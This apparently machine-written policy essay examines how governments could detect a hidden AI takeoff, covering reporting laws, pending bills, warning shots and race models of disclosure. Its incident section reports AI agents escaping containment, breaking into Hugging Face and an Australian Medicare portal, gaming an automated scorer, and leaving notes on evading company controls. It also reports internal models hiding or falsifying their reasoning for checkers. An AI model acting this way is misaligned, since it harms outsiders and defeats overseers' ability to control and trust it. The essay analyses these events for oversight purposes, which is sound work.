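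Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. It tested Claude Mythos Preview while the model was unavailable to the public. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. The testers found several ways past these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. This access is valuable, but it shows officials how well a safeguard works, not how fast a company's research is moving.

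### Rules that start at release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* traces the weakness of current rules to product law. A toy has a finished version and a sale date, so a regulator can tie legal duties to that date. An internal model may have neither. A company can retrain it on private data, connect it to other systems and give it new permissions week by week, with no customers who need a stable version.

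Regulators oversee dangerous industries before products are sold. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before they test a medicine on people. Most of the duties on AI companies begin when they release a product.

The paper finds three gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed moments, and regulators who don't know what exists. The third is circular, because officials need information to start an inquiry but can get that information only through an inquiry. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let regulators request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. They could also enforce the law only after a release.

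The paper analysed the laws as they stood in January 2026. New York has since finalized RAISE, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so details of that law may have changed.

| Law | Internal use | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Covers systems a company puts into service for itself, unless built solely for scientific research | Model report at market entry; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries at most |
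| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk from it | Summary every three months; incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Summary every three months; incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not the summaries |

The European rules probably cover many internal systems. But for an unreleased model, the main document officials get is the company's general safety framework, which may reveal little about that model. The code requires more for models on the market. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report on such a model must describe its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. European officials may therefore learn more about the internal use of a released model than about that of an unreleased one.

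Under the Act's one earlier requirement, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations of training compute. This notice could reveal a large model's existence before its release, though not what it can do. A company with no plans to sell the model in Europe might argue that it does not have to give notice.

California's and New York's laws are the most relevant to a hidden takeoff because they explicitly cover internal use. Companies still have considerable discretion, since neither law defines when a company is using a model "extensively" inside or specifies which changes to a system require an update between reports. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. New York also requires developers to register, but registration identifies only the company, not its models.

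The summaries are about catastrophic risk, while a hidden takeoff is about pace. A company could truthfully report that it considers the risk low and leave out that AI now does most of its research. A quarterly schedule would also be slow in a takeoff. If progress sped up as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the summary covering months 15 to 18 after full automation would describe

∫ 1/(1 − t/20) dt = 20 ln(5/2) ≈ 18 months

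of progress at today's pace. The same summary now describes three.

### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues group their proposed contents for these reports under four headings. The questions also cover public models that do sensitive work inside the company.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, where they are much stronger, and how they score on tests relevant to AI research. It would also report what share of the computing it uses internally to run models goes to internal models. That share may be the most useful number on the list for detecting a takeoff, because satellites cannot measure it and companies cannot max it out as they can a benchmark. Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the tests they favour are nearly maxed out.

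On usage, they ask which tasks the models do, how long the models typically run without human direction (seconds, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. A fall in that proportion would be an early sign that people were leaving the research to machines, though it might also mean the company had become careless.

The questions on safety measures cover how a company monitors its models, whether it has tried to make a model fool the monitors, and how the model scores in tests for misbehaviour. The governance questions cover forbidden uses, responses to worrying behaviour, and roughly how many employees have access. A company that cleared 12 of its 5,000 staff to use its best model would be in a very different position from one where everybody used it.

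One proposal is for AI developers to report test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

### Bills and drafts

| Proposal | What it would add | Would it reach a model that never leaves the company? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Probably not | In House committees since November |
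| FRONTIER Act, reworked | Disclosure and audits of AI that builds AI | Yes, if the text matches the reports | Still a draft, without its Republican co-author |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation plan | Disclosure of how firms use AI to develop models | Yes | An advocacy group's proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, public reports and regular outside reviews | Partly, through the reviews | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
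| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Official requests for figures on automated research | Only if the company takes part | Announced in August |

The American AI Security Act is the strictest of these on testing. Under the bill, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, developers would have to give the NSA a model and information about its training and safety tests before first releasing it, or before deploying it after a substantial change. MeriTalk reports that a company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Unless the regulations defined "deployment" to include internal use, a company could avoid review by using its best model only internally.

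The FRONTIER Act has changed more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), that version would license outside organizations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since been adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This addition matters most here because AI building new models with little human involvement is very close to the definition of an intelligence explosion. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

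Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October).

Anthropic's draft bill builds on a framework the company published in June, which would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer as well as its models. Officials could learn about internal systems this way, but evaluators would have to notify the department only of an imminent risk, within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model if the danger exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed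 or seriously injured. An explosive speed-up in research would not meet that test by itself. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Dario Amodei went further in an outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model may help develop its successor. A waiting period would be a much better trigger than release because it would start when the model became useful for research.

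None of this is law. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will be short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In September Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation, so a strict bill would probably need Republican support.

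### Leaks, burden and licences by another name

The most serious objection to these reports is that they would show thieves what to target. A government file on every company's best unreleased model would attract foreign intelligence services, and the American AI Security Act would add training information to it. The June order promises protection for confidential material, but that protection depends on the agency's security. Charnock and colleagues reply that public reports can stay general while sensitive details go through secure channels, as they do in established audits.

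Officials may need very little secret information to notice a takeoff. For example, the share of research that AI does without human review is a single number that doesn't reveal a training method. Competitors' reactions are a bigger worry. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that news of a large shift of computing power into research could push rivals to do the same, which is a good reason to report such a shift to a regulator first.

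The burden on companies looks manageable if the rules cover only the largest. Anthropic already calculates and publishes the share of its research that AI leads. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that any measure should impose little burden even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Reporting a few figures a company already has would meet that standard more easily than compulsory testing, since some of the harder benchmarks take a lot of computing power and care to run.

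Keeping rules secret adds to the burden they impose. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the White House framework are large, and that open-source developers were mostly left out.

Others worry that disclosing unreleased models to governments will turn into needing permission to release them. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who warned that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice and preferred a civilian agency working mostly in the open. OpenAI's blueprint would make government evaluation compulsory for the most capable models but give the evaluators no power to block a release. That addresses the fear of licensing, but officials could do little if an evaluation found a serious problem.

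### Who would read the reports

A quarterly summary shortens a government's awareness lag only if its officials can interpret it. If a company reports that AI leads 25% of its research, they need to know what "leads" means, who did the rating and whether the figure is comparable to last quarter's. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask for both such estimates and the methods behind them.

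The evaluators belong to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, 40 people would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for computing power. The center dismissed a director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

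According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the Associated Press report, two former officials said that the staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to suit the industry, while others think the center might gain influence and money. Both could be right, and the White House may learn sooner what a model can do while Congress and the public, who used to read the center's reports, learn less.

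Nobody appears to have surveyed what legislators know about unreleased models, so the evidence is indirect. Congress began asking in August why the center's reports had stopped, which suggests that some members had relied on them. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the monitoring bill, said that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were automating research. He was promoting his bill, but he would have had little reason to present himself as uninformed if he had been well briefed. Whitesides will also co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out what happened. That is quicker than building a staff of experts, though some of those contacts will work for the company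 whose system failed.

Gottheimer says outside testing organizations cannot replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Clearances matter less for internal models, where the company decides who gets access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. One skilled person with inside access can evidently learn things a company's summary would leave out, perhaps because the company doesn't know them either.

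Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the target for independent board committees to review compliance. The Accord covers models during training as well as after deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the auditors could see systems that the public cannot. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the audits will inform governments only if the findings are shared with them.

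## Warning shots when the most capable systems are out of sight

If no law requires a company to report on an unreleased model, officials may first learn about the model from an accident. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger clearly enough to change what people do. It takes six steps: the event happens, somebody detects it, investigators trace it to its cause, somebody discloses it, other people believe it, and they act.

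Once an event has happened, the chance that it leads to action is

P(action) = p(detected) × p(traced) × p(disclosed) × p(believed) × p(acted on)

where each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded. If each is 80%, about one event in three leads to action. If secrecy halves the first three to 40% and leaves the other two alone, only one event in 24 does. These percentages are invented, but they show that moderate secrecy at several steps can suppress nearly all warnings.

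| Step | How it can fail with an unreleased model |
|---|---|
| The event happens | Few people use the model, so it has few small failures in public |
| Somebody detects it | Only the developer can watch the model, and its monitoring may miss things |
| Investigators trace it | A victim sees the damage, but the evidence of the cause is in the developer's records |
| Somebody discloses it | The developer may be the only one who knows |
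| Others believe it | Outsiders cannot test the model themselves |
| People act | Officials may hear too late, or have no rule that applies |

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their models broke out of a controlled environment or gained access to someone else's systems. The days in the table count from the start of each incident, and the Medicare dates are Australian.

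| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organizations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July (91 to 120 days after the earliest) |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July (9 days) | About 20 July (9 days) | Attack on 16 July (5 days), OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) |
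| OpenAI agent, escape during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September (5 days at most) |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). The dates for the September escape come from the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026).

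The public learned of the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion, went to law enforcement, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), and could not have traced the agent alone because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

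It is unclear whether OpenAI would have found this out by itself. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in The Straits Times, reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. Both accounts could be true, since the alert came three days after the announcement. The article also reports earlier warning signs, including notes an agent had left with instructions for getting around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. It later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

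Few people doubted OpenAI's admission, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing confession. Outsiders took longer to learn what the agents had been trying to do. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives pressed for details, and that on 24 July OpenAI promised a report but gave no date. It published the report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. OpenAI had first said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, found that the agents could already produce answers that looked right. The agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This is more worrying than ordinary cheating, because the agents were trying to defeat the check on their own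 work.

Outsiders could establish this only because OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from the week of the attack. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* reports that the investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on the strongest model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that it deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

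### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, went much more slowly. An internal OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending got into files behind a public statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Reuters called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

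The Australian government did not notice the June Medicare breach. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI had begun looking into its models' wider activity after the Hugging Face attack in July, so that attack probably led to the discovery of the Medicare breach.

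OpenAI then took 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare. It used a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public 14 days after it. OpenAI's delay therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days, and the government's for the rest. The widely quoted figure of 84 days, used in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, is counted from 18 June, the US date of the breach.

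On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to cover the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Some delay makes sense, because announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it would help other attackers. But the delay also means the public hears last about incidents that affect outsiders, which are the most useful as warnings.

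### What the list of incidents leaves out

The table shows that at least two leading developers lost control of internal systems in ways that affected outsiders, and that the news could take more than three months to become public. It omits incidents that nobody detected or disclosed, so it cannot show how often this happens. It also cannot show which company is most careless, because a company that hides its accidents will have a better record than one that publishes them.

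Disclosure may have become much faster over the year, as the last column suggests, but the table would look similar even if nothing had improved. In early December, it can include recent incidents only if somebody disclosed them fairly quickly. If another incident had happened on 20 September and taken as long to come out as the Medicare breach, the public would not hear of it until 26 December.

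### What followed

Developers acted first. By 21 July OpenAI was tightening control of its research systems, which slowed its research. It later paused training aimed at new products for two weeks, according to Axios' "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again after the September escape, its second pause in three months. Pauses set a company back, but the company decides what they cover and when they end.

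The voluntary White House accord came on 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The incidents may have helped persuade the companies to sign, but the companies also had other reasons, including a wish to avoid stricter rules. The October guidance on reporting these incidents is also voluntary. Almost five months after the attack, Congress had passed none of the bills that would make reporting compulsory.

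Australia's government went further. AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI and why Australian agencies had missed the breach. A taskforce is reviewing how the government handles such incidents, and its findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027, more than six months after the breach. ACS describes the breach as giving the government "more fuel" for that legislation, suggesting that ministers already wanted it.

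Existing criminal law is already binding, but it fits these cases badly because hacking laws usually depend on what a person meant to do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles similarly said that nobody had asked the Medicare agent to get past the barrier.

### Is there a fire alarm for advanced AI?

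Years before these incidents, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that no warning would ever be clear enough. In Yudkowsky (2017), *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, he starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. If each member of a group had behaved like a student sitting alone, at least one would have reacted in 98% of groups:

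1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Yudkowsky thinks people in groups hold back from reacting to possible danger because they fear looking foolish. He considers smoke under a door better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to go. He predicted that no event short of AGI itself would make people as comfortable reacting to AI, since they could always argue about what an event meant.

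Yudkowsky also argued that outsiders are poorly placed to predict a breakthrough, because its date depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else has to judge by what they know themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. If even the inventor could not predict his own success, people outside the leading project have little chance. Yudkowsky gave substantial probability to outsiders seeing few signs "until Hiroshima".

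Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that societies need an alarm. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even when an alarm rang. She thinks concern usually grows in small steps, as one person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and each makes it easier for the next to speak. Concern about early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition until scientists met at the Asilomar conference to discuss the risks. Even Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

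Grace also notes that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the bell rings partly because someone in authority decided in advance that they must. That person was in no danger at the time, so writing the rule did not look like panic. A government could likewise decide beforehand that a certain kind of AI incident, or a certain level of automated research, will trigger an inspection or a pause.

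As Yudkowsky predicted, people have kept arguing about the signs. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, suggests that a typical warning shot would be an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, while a typical fire alarm would be a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, if people had agreed in advance that this meant human-level reasoning was near. By the summer of 2026 AI had done both, but people had not agreed beforehand on what the medal would mean. When OpenAI's president suggested in September that GPT-6 Astra might count as AGI, people were still arguing over which of its test scores to believe.

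His predictions about people's behavior have held up less well. He expected the heads of major research groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end. On 23 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology. They may also have had commercial motives, but people could evidently voice alarm without embarrassment before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. That fits Grace's account of gradually rising concern.

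Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that fails badly and obviously will not suddenly become competent after one shock. OpenAI's record is mixed. Another agent escaped 69 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, but this time the company stopped the training run and told the public within five days.

Grace's gradual process depends on time and visible evidence, and a hidden takeoff would provide little of either. The 80 days between the July attack and a voluntary accord would be about two thirds of a four-month takeoff. Scientists worried about recombinant DNA could discuss experiments that their colleagues had described openly, but researchers outside an AI company can discuss an internal model only if the company or an accident reveals it.

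### Accidents as a substitute for openness

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. One objection is that society learns from small public failures, while an internal model could develop worse faults without anyone outside seeing them. Mills's anonymous sources said, for example, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people checking them. No outsider was harmed, so no victim could report it, and the public knows of it only through a leak.

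The opposing argument is that internal models still affect the outside world, because developers test them on networks and let them do research online. Every incident in the table involved internal testing, training or research. Internal models may even cause more accidents than public ones. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters that companies often run models internally without their usual safeguards, and that this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into the three organizations.

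The evidence from 2026 favors the second argument, but only for certain dangers. An accident can reveal that a model is good at hacking or that its developer cannot control it. The Hugging Face attack also revealed that OpenAI had a prototype stronger than its released models, but not how much of the company's research was being done by AI, which an observer would most need to know to recognize a takeoff. If a model speeds up research without leaving the company's network, there are no victims to report it.

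Accidents may also become rarer as companies respond to them. The table lists four in about six months. If they continued independently at that rate, there would be a 93% chance of at least one during a four-month takeoff. If better containment cut the rate tenfold, the chance would fall to about 23%. Better containment is worth having, but it would remove most of the accidental warnings that the public now gets. More capable agents working in larger numbers could push the rate back up, though they might hide their tracks better than the agents of 2026 did.

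## Would earlier disclosure make the outcome safer?

Accidents and leaks reveal internal AI systems haphazardly, so some people want developers to disclose them deliberately, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would require some disclosure. Whether this would make a takeoff safer depends on how outsiders would use the information and how rivals would react.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

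Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to keep it secret for some months while using it to build stronger systems. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he argues that only a few dozen people would then check whether the newest AI could be trusted. Company leaders and a few officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. He thinks the most likely result is an AI with goals its makers didn't intend, run by people who believe it is safe. Engineers can find and fix most faults, but some could lead a system to stop people from noticing them. In a system more capable than its makers, one such fault could be catastrophic.

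Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, the same small group would hold enormous power. They could use the AI to take over the government, or ask it how to avoid prosecution for their earlier recklessness. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early, partly for protection. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

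Kokotajlo used to think openness would be worse. He feared that it would intensify the race and that a developer who cut corners on safety would win, so he wanted good people to win instead. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway, much as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project. He also thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

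Under his proposals, a company whose models passed an agreed benchmark score would publish the results of its best internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally. It would also publish a safety case, which is its argument that the system is not a danger to the public, and employees could criticize that argument publicly without approval. He does not want companies to publish everything. They would keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists.

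Kokotajlo thinks earlier disclosure would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety problem. Going from a team of 40 to 10,000 researchers, for example, would be a 250-fold increase. But outsiders who can only send a model questions will learn less than staff who can inspect its training.

His claim about the race is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in 2026 for safety reasons, so they were not going as fast as they could. An announcement also reaches every competitor, not only a government with spies. But his arguments about who checks the AI and who controls it would still hold even if he were wrong about the race.

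### The case for holding back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes several kinds of openness. Publishing scientific ideas and source code helps weaker teams catch up, which takes away the leader's room to be careful. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken if it did the same, perhaps by a less careful rival. The same problem arises if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

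Bostrom thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good if it gives away little else. One of his reasons supports Kokotajlo's position. People can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside reviewers should therefore help safety work more than capabilities work.

Bostrom is less sure about disclosing capabilities, which would help governments and the public prepare but might also intensify the race. Some officials may also fear that public debate would cause alarm and little useful action, and he mentions the European dispute over genetically modified crops as a case they might cite. But secrecy does not remove the risk of alarm. Acharya and Delaney, in AI Frontiers, point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new American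 nuclear plants stalled until 2013. They conclude that governments should set standards before an accident forces them to.

Besides pointing thieves to a target, disclosure can show criminals what is now possible. Published scores add less to this danger than published weights, and thieves may not need the scores. Acharya and Delaney report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models.

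### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about AI races mathematically. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

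With two teams, the safety each one chooses depends on what it knows. Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ / 2e

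or the team chooses complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (1 + e), again up to 1, so stronger teams are more careful.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to discourage the laggard from overtaking. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To draw level, the laggard would have to lower its safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so it tries to overtake whenever es is greater than Δ. The leader prevents this by reducing its own safety to

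s = Δ / e

At maximum enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more runs none. Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
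| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, knowing the rival's capability makes disaster more likely. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When teams know both capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever they are close. This happens more often, since the chance that the teams are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%, compared with 1% for both being in the bottom tenth. In the last row, where there is less enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes disaster less likely, because a laggard that can see the gap is more willing to let the leader win, so the leader can be more careful.

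The table is a poor argument for secrecy in general. Companies know at least roughly what their own models can do, so the safest column isn't achievable, and the useful comparison is between the last two. Rivals who have already spied on each other are in the last column, so telling the public would add no risk to their race, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But spying often informs only one side, and the model doesn't cover that case.

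The result also depends on teams choosing their safety levels once, with no chance to respond to each other or make an agreement. In the model, the most capable team always wins if all are equally careful, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model leaves out safety help from people outside the race, which is the main benefit Kokotajlo expects from disclosure.

### Luck, and time to respond

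Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but let the weaker team win by luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 beats team 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A team that is ahead by 0.5 wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and 99% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

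In one example from the later model, with high enmity and μ at 1.44, disclosure is riskier than secrecy if m is above 6 and safer if it is below 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time, so the race has to be quite predictable before secrecy is safer. In both models, enmity makes disaster more likely, and rivals who know they are close are dangerous. The models differ on disclosure between bitter rivals, which can reduce risk in the later model if luck matters enough.

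Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster in their model. Each side then becomes less careful, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This model is closer to what happened in 2026, when internal systems at two companies caused harm before anyone had won a race.

Their historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. They suggest that the United States might not have raced to build missiles if it had known the truth about the missile gap. But knowing that a rival is far behind does not always end a race. The United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and it increased its total to more than 1,000 by 1965.

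Developers who know they are behind may not act more safely either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and their position and their rival's earlier choices predicted unsafe development better than their general appetite for risk did. This finding comes from exploratory analysis of a game, but it is evidence against the idea that those who fall behind calmly give up.

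The case for disclosure is stronger in the newest theoretical models, where firms can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the firms can hold development to the pace of safety research without government enforcement, because each knows the other will react if it speeds up. Hidden capabilities weaken this restraint. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development, and outsiders see a firm's internal AI models six months late. A firm that switches to full speed can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival notices.

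In the companion paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that partial transparency can backfire. When firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, a firm that can see sooner whether its rival has stopped loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, though a larger one makes it possible again.

Armstrong's model is most relevant if firms expect one final sprint. Fudenberg and Koh's is most relevant if firms can still see each other's progress and slow down. A takeoff could move the industry from the second situation to the first, because a small lead in automated research may grow quickly. That favors disclosing capabilities before a takeoff, while luck still matters and firms have time to react.

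### What to disclose, and to whom

The arguments about earlier disclosure depend on whether a test score or a copy of the model is shared, and on who receives it. Each cell below gives the main benefit and the main drawback.

| What the company discloses | To a regulator | To vetted researchers | To everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | Officials can prepare; a leak could spur rivals | Experts can check the company's tests; rivals will probably hear | The public can object and rivals can slow down together; rivals may race harder instead, and people may panic |
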